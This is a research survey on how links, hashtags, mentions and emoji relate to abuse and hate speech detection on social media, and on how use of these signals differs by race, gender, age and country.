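Chatzakou and colleagues calculated each user's average number of links per tweet. The table shows the median and the highest of these averages for abusive users, spammers and normal users.

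| Group | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Bullies | 1.0 | 1.17 |
| Aggressors | 0.9 | 2.00 |
| Spammers | 1.0 | 2.38 |
| Normal users | 0.6 | 1.38 |

The number of links per tweet distinguishes normal users from the rest, but not bullies from spammers. The gap between bullies and normal users is about as large as the gap between the Gamergate group (1.00 links per tweet) and the random sample (0.54). Nearly all the abusive users came from the hashtag part of the data, so the higher link rate may be shared by everyone who tweeted about those topics, abusive or not. Basketball fans posted almost as many links per tweet (0.94) as the Gamergate group.

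The researchers attribute this to Gamergate users spreading information about their cause and using Twitter somewhat like a news service. A link would then be a sign of campaigning or sharing news, which people can do with or without abuse.

*Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* again reports the opposite, with hateful users posting fewer links per tweet than normal users. The researchers examined links and hashtags because earlier work had used them to detect spammers, and they concluded that hateful users don't behave like spammers or rely on automated posting.

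Whether links seem to predict abuse can depend on how researchers treat spam. Founta and colleagues' spam label covers malicious links, so links and spam are bound to occur together in their data. They did not publish link rates for each label, so the next table uses invented ones: 20% of abusive and hateful tweets contain links, compared with 30% of normal tweets and 80% of spam. It combines these rates with the actual share of each label in their annotations.

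| Treatment of spam | Link rate in the group to detect | Link rate in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 20% | 30% |
| Counted as harmless | 20% | 44% |
| Counted as unwanted, along with abuse | 53% | 30% |

All three rows use the same abusive tweets but treat spam differently. A link is weak evidence that a post is harmless when spam is removed, and stronger evidence when spam counts as harmless. If a platform wants one detector for everything unwanted, spam is grouped with abuse, and a link becomes evidence that a post is unwanted.

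Spam also makes abusive users harder to find. When Chatzakou and colleagues removed users labelled as spammers and retrained their classifier, its recall for bullies rose from 43% to 61% and its precision from 41% to 56%. They did not test how much of the earlier confusion came from links. The classifier's most useful features mainly described the account and its network of followers.

Links can also be a sign of automation. García-Recuero and colleagues describe an account that posted two nearly identical tweets two seconds apart, using a service that schedules posts automatically. Each tweet mentioned the same three users to thank them for following, and added three hashtags and a link to a fundraising site. Neither tweet insulted anyone, but the researchers considered both abusive because their definition of abuse includes deception. Their annotators did not label the tweets as abuse.

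The researchers followed the shortened link to its destination to judge the site. A link count leaves this information out, because a link to a newspaper, a hate forum or a fake charity counts as one in each case. A reputation feature would record what a list of known sites shows about the final address, for example whether other users had reported it for scams or harassment.

Reputation can mislead, though, when it belongs to a host or domain that many unrelated users share. García-Recuero and colleagues doubted the fundraising site partly because of reports that its host, Shopify, also served domains distributing malware. Shopify hosts online shops for many unrelated businesses, so those reports are weak evidence about any one of them. YouTube poses a similar problem, since a single domain holds both harassment videos and cooking lessons.

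Even a reliable rating of a page doesn't show why someone shared it. People link to racist articles to condemn them, and they link to accurate crime reports to stir up hatred of immigrants. Chiril and colleagues quote two tweets from the contest data that use the same slur for refugees and end in a link. One describes a crime and is officially labelled hateful. The other declares that Poland will not accept a single refugee and is officially labelled not hateful, although Chiril and colleagues thought it was the more hateful of the two. Rating the linked pages would not settle that disagreement.

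None of these studies tested whether a site's reputation predicts abuse better than the presence of a link.

### How the associations differ between datasets

The next table shows whether abusive or hateful users and posts had more or fewer of each signal than normal ones.

| Study and source of the data | Mentions | Hashtags | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Cyberbullying and Cyberaggression in Social Media*: hashtag search plus random sample | Fewer | More | More |
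| *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*: no hashtag search | No figure | Fewer | Fewer |
| García-Recuero and colleagues: tweets mentioning likely victims | Fewer, but always at least one | Fewer | No figure |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues: tweets containing slur-lexicon terms | Model used "@", direction unknown | No figure | No figure |
| ElSherief and colleagues: hateful terms plus a mention and "you" | Fixed by the search | No figure | No figure |
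| Founta and colleagues: mostly a random sample | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| **Do the studies agree?** | **Yes, but only two can be compared** | **No** | **No** |

Abusive users used more hashtags than other users where researchers had found the posts by searching for hashtags, and fewer where they had not. A logistic regression trained on the Gamergate data would probably give the hashtag count a positive weight. If the model were then applied to tweets sent to likely victims, that weight would tend to raise the abuse scores of acceptable tweets more than those of abusive ones.

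## Emoji in abusive posts

A comment of three red hearts and a comment of three monkeys have the same emoji count and no words to distinguish them. Under a photo of a Black footballer, the monkeys are probably racist, but under a zoo video they would be harmless. A detector therefore needs data on both which emoji a comment contains and what it was posted under.

### The Euro 2020 final

After England lost the men's Euro 2020 football final on penalties in July 2021, racist comments, many with monkey emoji, flooded the Instagram accounts of three Black England players, Bukayo Saka, Marcus Rashford and Jadon Sancho. In *Instagram admits moderation mistake over racist comments*, BBC News describes reporting to Instagram a comment on Saka's account that contained several orangutan emoji. Within minutes, Instagram replied that its technology had found that the comment "probably doesn't go against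 our guidelines".

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said this was a mistake. Instagram used software to decide which user reports needed attention first, and according to Mosseri, "we were mistakenly marking some of these as benign comments". These reports should have gone to human moderators but did not. Mosseri said that Instagram had fixed the problem, and that emoji are difficult in the same way as words whose meaning depends on context. He did not say why the software had rated the comments as benign, so we can't tell whether it misinterpreted the emoji or largely ignored them.

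The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, told BBC News that 88 of the 105 accounts it had identified as racially abusing the players were still online (84%). The group's summary, *Euro ’21 Final, racism and Instagram*, gives 94%, which may come from an earlier check.

In a study of tweets sent to footballers in 2020, most of the racist tweets contained no emoji. The study, which Oversight Board member Owono cites in *Meta Action on Emoji-Based Racism is Welcome as World Cup Begins* (2026), found more than 3,000 explicitly abusive tweets. Of these, 56% were racist, and 29% of the racist tweets used emoji. A filter that looked only for emoji would have missed the other 71%.

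Meta, which owns Instagram, was still missing similar posts in 2025. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) covers two. One was a Brazilian Facebook video, captioned with a single monkey emoji, that used a film scene about two men fighting over a monkey to mock football clubs competing for young Brazilian players. The other was an Instagram comment under a video condemning racism in Ireland. The commenter used monkey emoji to refer to Black people and looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street.

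Meta's classifiers flagged both posts as possible violations but took no action. They classified the Brazilian post as acceptable and could not confidently identify the Irish comment as English. Users reported the two posts 74 times in total, and human reviewers left both up on appeal. Meta removed them only after the Board selected the cases.

The Oversight Board also examined the 150 public posts with a monkey emoji that drew the most engagement on each platform over a year. In most of them, the emoji accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users posted the emoji to dehumanise them, and others used it to comment on racism they had encountered. Some people who appeared to be Black used it humorously about themselves. Banning the emoji would therefore remove many harmless posts, including some that object to racism. Meta says that it does not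 treat any emoji as a violation in itself and that it tells reviewers to consider the whole post and its context.

Meta now uses large language models to recheck posts, mainly those its other systems have flagged for removal. This could prevent wrongful removals, but it would not have caught either of these posts, because the classifiers had not flagged them. The Board asked Meta to audit its training data for examples of hateful emoji in all languages and to monitor such emoji around major sporting events. Owono reports that Meta agreed to both before the 2026 World Cup and says it updates its training data daily.

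### Which emoji appear in offensive tweets

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Language of Harm*, looked at a much wider range of emoji. They collected tweets from 2019, picked out those that were probably offensive with a classifier, and used GPT-4 to make the final decision, which left 9,285 tweets. Their definition of offensive includes any profanity, so some of these tweets may not have attacked anyone.

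GPT-4 then classified each emoji in these tweets as offensive in itself, worsening the offence, softening it, or unrelated to it. Few emoji were offensive in themselves, and the ten most common of these, which included the middle finger, did not appear in the top ten for any other category. The top tens for the other three categories overlapped considerably. The same emoji could worsen an insult in one tweet and soften it in another, so even a separate count for each emoji would often be ambiguous.

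In *Emojis as Graphical Hate Speech Markers*, Lazareva similarly concluded that emoji in hate speech on three Russian social networks clarified what a message meant but did not work as hate speech on their own. The comments to the England players are an exception only if they are read without the player's photo, which made the target clear.

To find out how often particular emoji accompany offensive language, Zhou and colleagues took 1,000 random tweets for each of the emoji that were most common in the four roles, and GPT-4o labelled them. They sorted the emoji into three groups:

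- **Over 30% of tweets offensive:** mostly pictures of objects that people use to dehumanise others or to suggest body parts.
- **Between 20% and 30%:** mostly emoji expressing negative feelings.
- **Under 20%:** mostly positive or neutral emoji.

Even in the top group, an emoji just above the 30% line would appear in inoffensive tweets more than twice as often as in offensive ones. Users also added positive emoji to sexual harassment, including kisses and heart-eyed faces, which score high in sentiment rankings.

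Language models produced all these labels. If GPT-4o tended to label a tweet offensive because it contained the pile of poo emoji, the measured rate for that emoji would be too high.

### Learning abusive words from the middle finger

A few emoji are reliable enough to serve as labels. In sentiment research, smileys had been used to label tweets as happy or sad without manual annotation, but abuse seemed to have no equivalent. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer (2021), in *Exploiting Emojis for Abusive Language Detection*, tested whether an insulting emoji could serve this purpose. People who post a middle finger emoji often write insults too, using many different words. A program could therefore use the emoji to find abusive words that no one had listed.

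The researchers chose eight emoji that earlier research had connected with violence, taboo subjects, anger, disgust or dehumanisation: the angry face, oncoming fist, middle finger, monkey face, pistol, pile of poo, skull and crossbones, and vomiting face. They compared 10,000 tweets containing each emoji with 10,000 random tweets, which they treated as harmless because abuse is rare even on Twitter. They then ranked about 7,000 negative English words by how strongly each was associated with the emoji, and checked the top-ranked words against an existing lexicon of abusive words.

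Their first ranking used PMI. With equal numbers of tweets in the two groups, and ignoring differences in tweet length, the score of a word w reduces to

PMI(w, emoji) = log₂(s / 0.5),

where s is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in tweets with the emoji. A word spread evenly over both groups scores 0, and a word that occurs only with the emoji scores 1, the maximum.

The middle finger emoji was the best of the eight overall. Of the 50 words most associated with it, 58% were in the abusive lexicon, compared with 48% for the next best emoji and 20% for a random ranking. But only 40% of its top ten words were abusive, and several other emoji did better. This may be because rare words can fill the top of a PMI ranking by chance. A word that occurs three times, always with the emoji, scores 1, while a word that occurs 200 times with the emoji and five times without it scores 0.96.

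The monkey face was not among the four best predictors, although racists use it. The method looks for abusive words near an emoji, so it can't learn from comments that use the emoji instead of those words. Many tweets with a monkey face are also presumably jokes or about monkeys.

Their second method, projection, starts from word embeddings. These are lists of numbers, 200 per word here, which a program has learned from a huge collection of tweets so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. The method learns one weight for each of the 200 positions and gives every word the score

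score(w) = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + a₂₀₀e₂₀₀,

where the e's are the word's numbers and the a's are the weights. It adds up the scores of the words in a tweet to predict whether the tweet came from the middle-finger group, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. The words with the highest scores are those most typical of tweets with a middle finger.

Unlike PMI, projection can score a word that never occurs in these tweets if its embedding resembles those of words that do. This helps most when data are scarce. With 500 tweets in each group, 60% of projection's top 100 words were abusive, compared with 26% of PMI's. With 100,000 tweets in each group, the figures were 70% for projection and 65% for PMI.

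Wiegand and Ruppenhofer also replaced the random tweets with sentences from ordinary web pages, which raised the abusive share of the top 50 words from 70% to 78%. But web pages contain much less casual swearing than random tweets, so the new comparison made it easier for merely rude words to count as abusive. The lexicon used for checking also included such words, so ranking them highly raised the score.

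They then labelled the top 200 words as abusive and 400 very common words as harmless, and spread these labels to other words with similar embeddings. This produced a lexicon of 1,250 abusive words. A program flags any post that contains at least one of them, without any training on labelled posts.

The table compares this lexicon with BERT on five datasets. For each test dataset, Wiegand and Ruppenhofer trained BERT separately on each of the other four, so each row has four BERT scores. The scores are macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

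| Test data | Emoji-based lexicon | BERT, average | BERT, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usenet posts | 75.0 | 70.0 | 62.9 and 76.7 |
| Posts from mixed sources | 69.2 | 61.8 | 58.0 and 66.9 |
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 62.4 | 59.9 | 55.4 and 63.2 |
| Wikipedia comments | 70.6 | 70.9 | 60.2 and 83.1 |
| Tweets from a SemEval contest | 72.8 | 65.8 | 59.3 and 72.6 |

On average, the lexicon beat BERT on four of the five datasets and narrowly lost on Wikipedia comments. But BERT's scores varied a lot with its training data. When trained on the SemEval tweets, it beat the lexicon on three of the four other datasets, with a 12.5-point lead on Wikipedia comments. The lexicon is therefore a good choice for someone without suitable labelled data, but BERT may be better for someone who has it.

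The lexicon also performed about as well as the best earlier one without needing manual labelling or language resources that exist mainly for English, which made the method attractive for other languages. German tweets with a middle finger were so rare that collecting 10,000 would have taken more than two months, so Wiegand and Ruppenhofer added tweets with the angry face, vomiting face and pile of poo. The resulting lexicons scored 64.1 on Portuguese tweets and 65.2 and 67.7 on two German datasets. A multilingual version of BERT trained on English tweets scored between 61.7 and 63.0.

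Another option is to use emoji to train a language model directly. *Hybrid Emoji-Based Masked Language Models for Zero-Shot Abusive Language Detection* (2020) reports better results in German, Italian and Spanish with this approach, but Wiegand and Ruppenhofer describe the gains as limited. They also point out that the 64 common emoji Felbo and colleagues used to train DeepMoji did not include the middle finger. Choosing emoji by frequency can leave out the ones most useful for detecting abuse.

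A word list can't detect implicit abuse, which contains no abusive words. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer accepted this limit because at the time they saw no reliable way to detect such abuse across datasets.

### Telling insults from ordinary swearing

Wiegand and Ruppenhofer also tested whether the middle finger emoji could help separate abusive uses of a swear word from harmless ones. They compared it with the presence of a username, a surface signal that doesn't indicate tone.

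Researchers collected 1,000 tweets containing each of two common swear words, one of them a gendered insult. Five people judged whether the word in each tweet was abusive or just profane. The majority judged it abusive in 24.8% of tweets with the gendered insult and 21.0% of tweets with the other word.

They then trained the same kind of simple classifier on different sets of automatically labelled tweets. In one set, tweets were labelled abusive if they contained the swear word and a middle finger emoji, and in another if they contained the swear word and a username, on the theory that abuse needs a target. The classifier's features were the words on either side of the swear word, nearby pronouns, other positive or negative words, quotation marks and exclamation marks. The scores are again macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

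| Source of the training labels | Gendered insult | Other swear word |
|---|---|---|
| Username present | 58.3 | 57.6 |
| Middle finger present | 66.3 | 71.7 |
| People who judged the same word in other tweets | 60.0 | 73.3 |
| No training: never call the word abusive | 42.9 | 44.1 |

The middle finger emoji was the better label for both words, by 8.0 and 14.1 points. For the gendered insult, it even worked better than human labels, perhaps because the annotators had followed different rules. They had labeled some tweets as aggressive even though the author was using the word about herself.

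Labels based on username mentions were slightly less accurate than never labelling the word abusive. Friends mention each other's usernames when they swear at each other affectionately. The middle finger emoji is much rarer than a mention, but it is a better indicator of how the author meant the word.

### Hatemoji: testing whether detectors understand emoji

Emoji can also change the meaning of a sentence or replace its most important word. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built a test for these uses. They drew on earlier research and 3,295 tweets to identify seven patterns of emoji use in hate speech. In some, an emoji replaces a threat, an insult or the name of a group. In others, an emoji at the end makes a neutral sentence hateful, or a cheerful emoji follows a hateful sentence.

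For each pattern, the researchers wrote sentence templates with a gap for the group and a gap for the emoji. Filling the group gap with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people and Muslims produced 2,126 hateful sentences. The researchers made small changes to the templates to create 1,804 matching sentences, for example by directing the hatred at spiders instead of people, replacing a threat with a kind word, or writing out the emoji in words. Three trained annotators labelled all 3,930 sentences. The researchers reviewed 289 that caused disagreement or seemed unrealistic, and replaced 119 of them.

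They tested the Perspective API's score for attacks on identity and a research model. The research model was a transformer trained on about 469,000 posts from 11 datasets and on sentences that people had written to fool earlier versions of it. Perspective classified 69% of the test sentences correctly, and the research model 78%. A program that labeled every sentence hateful would have scored 68%, because that share of the sentences is hateful.

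The next table gives the share of correct answers for four kinds of sentence. The last column gives the research model's results after extra training on emoji.

| Kind of sentence | Correct label | Perspective | Research model | After emoji training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji replaces the name of the group | Hateful | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Emoji replace both the group and the threat or insult | Hateful | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
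| Negative emoji follows a neutral sentence about a group | Hateful | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Kind emoji appears where a threat would be | Harmless | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

When the researchers wrote the group's name in words instead of using an emoji, Perspective's score on the first kind of sentence rose from 0.14 to 0.98. It could detect the hatred but couldn't identify the group from the emoji. The last row shows the opposite error. Perspective usually classified sentences about wanting to "heart" all members of a group as hateful, apparently because of the group's name and the sentence structure.

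Perspective's 0.73 in the third row overstates how well it handles emoji. The sentences say something like "My new manager is a woman", followed by an emoji of disgust. When Kirk and colleagues removed the emoji, Perspective was right about only 35% of the plain sentences, so it had caught many of the hateful versions simply because they named a group such as women. Emoji training did little to fix this, and after the first two rounds the model still wrongly flagged more than half of the plain sentences.

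For that training, ten annotators spent three weeks writing sentences with emoji that the current model would misclassify. Two other people checked each sentence. The annotators then changed either the emoji or a few words so that the correct label flipped. In an example from an Oxford Internet Institute article, a sentence that uses an emoji to compare Black footballers to an animal becomes harmless if a heart replaces the animal, or if the words before the animal become "My favourite animals are". Swapping an emoji or changing only the words leaves the emoji count the same, so a model can't use the count to tell the two versions apart.

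The finished dataset had 5,912 sentences, half of them hateful. In the first week, the annotators fooled the model with more than 60% of their sentences. After the model trained on about 2,000 examples from that week, their success rate fell by 24 percentage points. Its F1 on test sentences with emoji rose from 0.49 to 0.77, while F1 on those without emoji barely changed (0.85 to 0.84). Two more weeks of examples brought almost no further improvement.

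Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences are short, in English and written for research, and cover only six groups and a small part of all emoji. A high score shows that a model lacks specific weaknesses but doesn't measure how well it would do on real posts. The models they tested are also from 2021.

### Replacing the emoji and keeping the words

Detection usually leads to removing or hiding a post. Zhou and colleagues proposed a milder response, in which a language model replaces harmful emoji and leaves the words alone. Their method has four steps:

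1. GPT-4o decides whether the tweet is offensive and, if so, in what way.
2. It assigns each emoji one of the four roles, using the researchers' findings about which emoji are common in which kind of offence.
3. It suggests replacements for emoji that are offensive in themselves or make the offence worse.
4. It writes a short explanation for the user.

The four-step method changed 7,142 of the 9,285 tweets. The researchers had people rate three versions of 200 tweets: the original, the four-step version and one from a simpler method that gave GPT-4o a single instruction to replace the emoji. Two people rated each version without seeing the others beside it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average offensiveness was 3.00 for the originals, 2.94 for the simpler method and 2.58 for the four-step method. Clarity and fluency hardly changed.

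The effect depended on the kind of offence. Ratings fell by 0.94 for racial and ethnic offence, 0.60 for violence and abuse, and 0.38 for sexual content, where the simpler method did equally well. The falls of 0.23 for political attacks and 0.05 for personal attacks were not statistically significant. The method cut the share of political tweets with a dehumanising emoji by 22.5 percentage points, but the insults in the words remained. One tweet called politicians excrement in both words and emoji, and replacing the emoji left its rating at 4.

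Most of the improvement came from tweets that were originally only mildly offensive. For serious abuse, replacing emoji could be counterproductive, because if a racist comparison depends on an emoji, replacing it makes the post look milder and removes the clearest evidence of what the author meant. The researchers did not test whether users would accept the suggestions.

### Coded emoji

Some groups give an ordinary emoji a second meaning that outsiders are unlikely to notice. *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe, VOX-Pol, 2025) describes comments under one widely viewed TikTok video. Some users combined emoji with numbers and symbols to signal that they were far right, and others used emoji to demean ethnic groups. Some explained the codes to newcomers, which made learning them part of joining the group. The researchers chose the video because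 it had attracted so much attention, so their findings can't show how common coded emoji are on TikTok.

An emoji with a coded hateful meaning is a poor predictor of abuse because most people who post it don't know the code. If only 1 in 200 posts with the emoji uses the hateful meaning, a rule that flags every post containing it will be wrong 99.5% of the time. People who use the code can also switch to another once it becomes widely known.

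A language model might do better by considering the rest of the post. In *EMODIS*, Huang, Yu and Yi (2025) tested this with 1,000 hand-written sentences, each containing an emoji with two possible meanings. The models answered a question about each sentence twice, with a different context each time. GPT-4 got both answers right for 58.8% of the sentences, compared with 88.5% for people. GPT-4 scored lowest, at 54.2% compared with 89.3% for people, when the meaning depended on social intent, such as whether a gesture was sincere or dismissive. The sentences were not about hate speech, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

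More recent models did well at detecting codes in *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026). Two people labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky according to whether they contained coded language on any subject, and 72 of the posts used emoji or other symbols as a code. GPT-5.4 identified about 60 of those 72 as coded with a basic prompt, and about 67 when the prompt also described the general ways in which people disguise meaning.

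The longer prompt also led to more false alarms. When GPT-5.4 marked the exact coded words or symbols in all 2,000 posts, the longer prompt raised its recall from 0.48 to 0.62 but lowered its precision from 0.79 to 0.71. Firoozfar and colleagues advise against automatically removing posts flagged this way, because vulnerable people also use codes to discuss sensitive subjects safely.

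## How use of these signals differs between groups of people

An abuse detector may respond indirectly to an author's race, gender or age even if it never receives that information. If one group uses a certain emoji more than others do, the emoji is a clue to who wrote the post, and a detector that gives it weight will treat that group's posts differently. Researchers call such a feature a proxy for group membership. A signal can be a proxy only if groups use it differently, and usage differs far more for some signals than for others.

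### Skin tones

The clearest evidence is about the five skin tones that people have been able to add to some emoji since 2015. In *Self-Representation on Twitter Using Emoji Skin Color Modifiers*, Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2018) randomly sampled 10,000 Twitter users who had posted at least one emoji that can have a skin tone, such as a thumbs-up. Annotators compared each user's profile photo with the five tones. The researchers discarded photos of groups, celebrities and animals, and any the annotators disagreed on. That left 4,099 users, who had written 5.86 million tweets.

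Darker-skinned users changed the default yellow emoji more often. When their tweets had an emoji that could take a skin tone, users with the second-darkest skin set the tone 82% of the time, compared with 52% for users with the lightest skin. Most people chose a tone close to their own. Only 0.14% of light-skinned users' tweets had a dark-toned emoji, and 0.24% of dark-skinned users' tweets had a light-toned one.

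This sample excluded anyone who never used such emoji. In *Emoji Skin Tone Modifiers*, Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2020) removed that restriction and studied 19,683 users in four samples. The last column of the table shows how much more likely users with the two darkest skin tones were than users with the two lightest to have ever added a tone to an emoji.

| Sample | Users | Share with the two darkest skin tones | Gap in ever adding a tone |
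|---|---|---|---|
| Johannesburg | 4,558 | 76% | 11.2 points |
| London | 4,603 | 11% | 16.3 points |
| New York | 4,523 | 19% | 8.8 points |
| Random | 5,999 | 9% | 11.1 points |

Light-skinned users in Johannesburg did not change the default yellow of emoji the most, although they should have if people changed it mainly to show that they looked different from their neighbours. The researchers suggest that dark-skinned people everywhere may see yellow as a light skin colour, or that being a minority on Twitter matters more than being one where they live.

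Knowing that someone has used a skin-toned emoji reveals little about their skin color. The study shows the real rates of use only in a graph, but suppose that 60% of lighter-skinned New Yorkers in the sample had used one, and 68.8% of darker-skinned ones. Darker-skinned people would then make up about 21% of those who had used one, barely more than their 19% share of the sample. The tone people choose reveals much more. Among New Yorkers who used the second-darkest tone most often, roughly four in five had dark skin, an estimate that uses the study's rounded percentages and assumes that people of all skin tones were equally likely to use toned emoji.

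Emoji skin tone is also a stable clue. People changed it less than 4% of the time between one use of an emoji and the next, partly because phones save the last choice.

A program that counts a thumbs-up with a skin tone as two emoji will therefore overcount emoji more for darker-skinned users, though the effect on an average tweet is small. Emoji that can take a skin tone appeared in about 8% of the tweets in the 2018 study. If users with the second-darkest skin tone and users with the lightest each included one such emoji in 8% of their tweets, the error would add about 67 emoji per 1,000 tweets for the first group and 43 for the second.

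A model can also respond to an emoji's skin tone itself. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) compared four large language models with older models built specifically for emoji. The language models handled skin tones well, while the older ones had severe gaps. The paper also found that the sentiment and meaning associated with an emoji varied with its skin tone. It studied models, not users, but its results suggest that a current detector could use skin tone as a clue.

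### Gender, age and country

The largest study of gender differences, *Through a Gender Lens* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2017), covers 401 million messages that 134,419 people in 183 countries typed on their phones with the same Android keyboard app. The users reported their own gender and had only two options. The messages came from many apps, so they include much more than public posts.

Women used emoji in 7.96% of their messages and men in 7.02%. With this much data, chance can't explain the gap, but an emoji is weak evidence of whether a woman or a man wrote a particular message. If women and men had sent equal numbers of messages, a message with an emoji would have a 53% chance of being from a woman.

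The use of individual emoji differed much more. The emoji most useful for telling women and men apart included two women holding hands, a birthday cake and a party popper. Of the people who had ever used the most informative emoji, 87.4% were women, compared with 53% of all users. Some differences were contrary to stereotype. For example, hearts made up a larger share of the emoji men used (19.4%) than of those women used (17.6%).

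Age can affect how people interpret an emoji as well as how often they use it. *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm* (2026) compared people aged 18 to 25 with people over 40. The two groups interpreted the "Smile" and "Bye" emoji on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, in opposite ways, although both considered themselves familiar with emoji. A classifier that has learned one group's meaning could misclassify the other group's messages even if both groups use the emoji equally often.

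The skin tones people choose for emoji also vary by country. *Skin Tone Emoji and Sentiment on Twitter* (2018) found that the tones used in a country roughly matched the skin tones of its population, but Robertson and colleagues' 2018 study found that light tones were far more common than dark ones in every region except North America. Both findings can be true if people in countries with darker-skinned populations use dark tones more than people elsewhere do, but still less than light ones. Robertson and colleagues suggest that unequal internet access may also play a part, since a country's Twitter users may not resemble its population.

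*Skin Tone Emoji and Sentiment on Twitter* also found that, worldwide, tweets containing emoji with darker skin tones were less positive. Countries also differ in language and in what people tweet about, so this doesn't show that darker-skinned people write more negatively. But a model trained on such tweets could learn the association.

### How many hashtags, and which ones

People of different races use hashtags at similar rates but often choose different ones. In *#greysanatomy vs. #yankees*, An and Weber (2016) studied a year of tweets from 346,050 Twitter users in New York. They used face-analysis software to estimate age, gender and race from profile photos.

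| Group | Tweets with at least one hashtag |
|---|---|
| White | 24.7% |
| African American | 22.1% |
| Asian | 21.7% |
| Women | 24.4% |
| Men | 23.4% |
| Aged 17 or under | 18.8% |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 28.9% |

In a collection with equal numbers of tweets from white and African American users, a tweet with a hashtag would have a 47% chance of being by an African American user, so a hashtag gives almost no information about the user's race. Hashtag use differs more by age, so a detector that treats hashtags as a sign of abuse would, other things being equal, give higher scores to middle-aged users than to teenagers.

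Gaps between groups can be larger when race, gender and age are combined. African American women aged 55 or over used a hashtag in 39.5% of their tweets, the highest rate of any group. But only 2.3% of users were in that age group, so there were probably about 500 of these women, and a few very active ones could have raised the figure.

The most popular hashtags were largely the same across groups, starting with #nyc. But #blacklivesmatter ranked fourth among African American users and 19th among white users. An and Weber looked for the hashtags that best separated each group from the rest. For African American users, these included #growingupblack and #betawards, about an awards show on Black Entertainment Television. For white users, they included several ice hockey tags, and for Asian users, tags about a Filipino television couple. In *Characterizing the Demographics Behind the #BlackLivesMatter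 Movement*, Olteanu, Weber and Gatica-Perez (2015) found that more African Americans than members of other groups used that hashtag, and that they used it more actively.

Some hashtags come from Black Twitter, a loose network of mostly Black American users who discuss news, television and everyday life. Brock (2012), in *From the Blackhand Side*, put Black Americans at over a quarter of US Twitter users at the time, so their conversations could easily become trending topics. Sharma, in *Black Twitter?*, discusses "Blacktags", hashtags that carry jokes and social commentary in Black vernacular, such as #ifsantawasblack and #inappropriatechurchsongs. Some contain words that are insults in other settings, as in #hoodhoe.

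Sharma's essay doesn't measure who used these tags, and he warns against treating them as the fixed behaviour of a group that already existed. In his view, Twitter's trending list and users constantly repeating the tags also helped to create Black Twitter. *The Role of Network and Identity in the Diffusion of Hashtags* (2024) describes how a tag can stay within a community. In this account, most people encounter the tag because someone they are connected to has posted it. Those who feel it expresses their identity are more likely to use it, which exposes more people in the same community. Outsiders who see it tend not to pass it on.

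Other hashtags are shared across groups. In tweets about the Me Too movement against sexual harassment and assault, *Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling in the Me Too Twitter Hashtag Activism* (2020) found that hashtags were mostly the same across demographic groups and differed more by gender than by race. One of the ten most common was #MAGA, from Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", and many people who used it were attacking Trump. A model that treated the tag as a sign of support for him would often be wrong.

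Magelinski and Carley (2023), in *Identity-Based Attribute Prototypes Distinguish Communities on Twitter*, examined four collections of roughly 4 to 30 million political tweets each. They found that communities had distinctive combinations of hashtags, mentions, emoji and phrases expressing identity. Most of these communities shared a political ideology, a location and language, or an interest. A rainbow flag or a national flag can also mark membership. Counting these signals without recording which ones were used would lose most of this information.

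### Replies, mentions and links

There is less evidence on mentions, and it is partly contradictory. Cesare (2017), in *United We Tweet?*, sampled 278 US Twitter users who had reported their own race, with tweet histories available for 213 of them. Black users addressed tweets to others less often than white users did. The Dish's *Twitter And Race* (2010) quotes the journalist Farhad Manjoo claiming the opposite, that more of young Black people's posts were replies, but it gives no figures. Cesare's evidence is better, although the sample is small and young people may have behaved differently in 2010.

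Differences in how often people tweet could explain part of any gap between racial groups in the share of tweets that are replies. According to A2 Independent's *10 facts About Americans and Twitter* (2022), replies made up 51% of infrequent users' tweets and 30% of more frequent users' tweets. In An and Weber's sample, the median African American user posted 164 tweets in a year and the median white user 131. A group that tweets more may therefore have a smaller share of replies for reasons unrelated to race.

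Pew Research Center's *How U.S. adults on Twitter use the site* reports that retweets made up a larger share of Democrats' posts, while replies made up a larger share of Republicans'. Both retweets and replies can add mentions automatically. If researchers remove retweets first, as Founta and colleagues did, Republicans' remaining tweets may well contain more mentions than Democrats'.

The evidence on links is weaker still. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which men used more links on social media than women, but they don't give the size of the difference. Cesare found that white users were more likely to use Twitter as a source of information, but her measures included how many verified accounts they followed, so this doesn't show that they posted more links. The tweets behind *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), a widely used source on African American English,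 can't be used to compare link use, because the researchers removed every tweet with a web address or three or more hashtags.

### Predicting who wrote a post

Another way to measure group differences is to train a classifier to predict an author's group. In *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) did this for race and ethnicity, using up to 3,200 recent tweets from each of 3,937 US Twitter users who had stated theirs in a survey. The table shows how well different kinds of information separated each group from everyone else, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

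| Information used | African American | Latino | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education and income | 0.630 | 0.638 | 0.659 | 0.618 |
| Single words | 0.866 | 0.708 | 0.768 | 0.795 |
| All text features | 0.870 | 0.710 | 0.781 | 0.797 |
| All text features and surname | 0.884 | 0.781 | 0.832 | 0.825 |

Single words did nearly as well as all the text features together. The most predictive words for African American users included "bout", "naw" and "trayvon", after Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager killed in Florida in 2012. The data included at least some hashtags, since #worldcup appears in a group of cricket words associated with Asian users. But Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar did not test hashtags or emoji separately, so their contribution is unknown.

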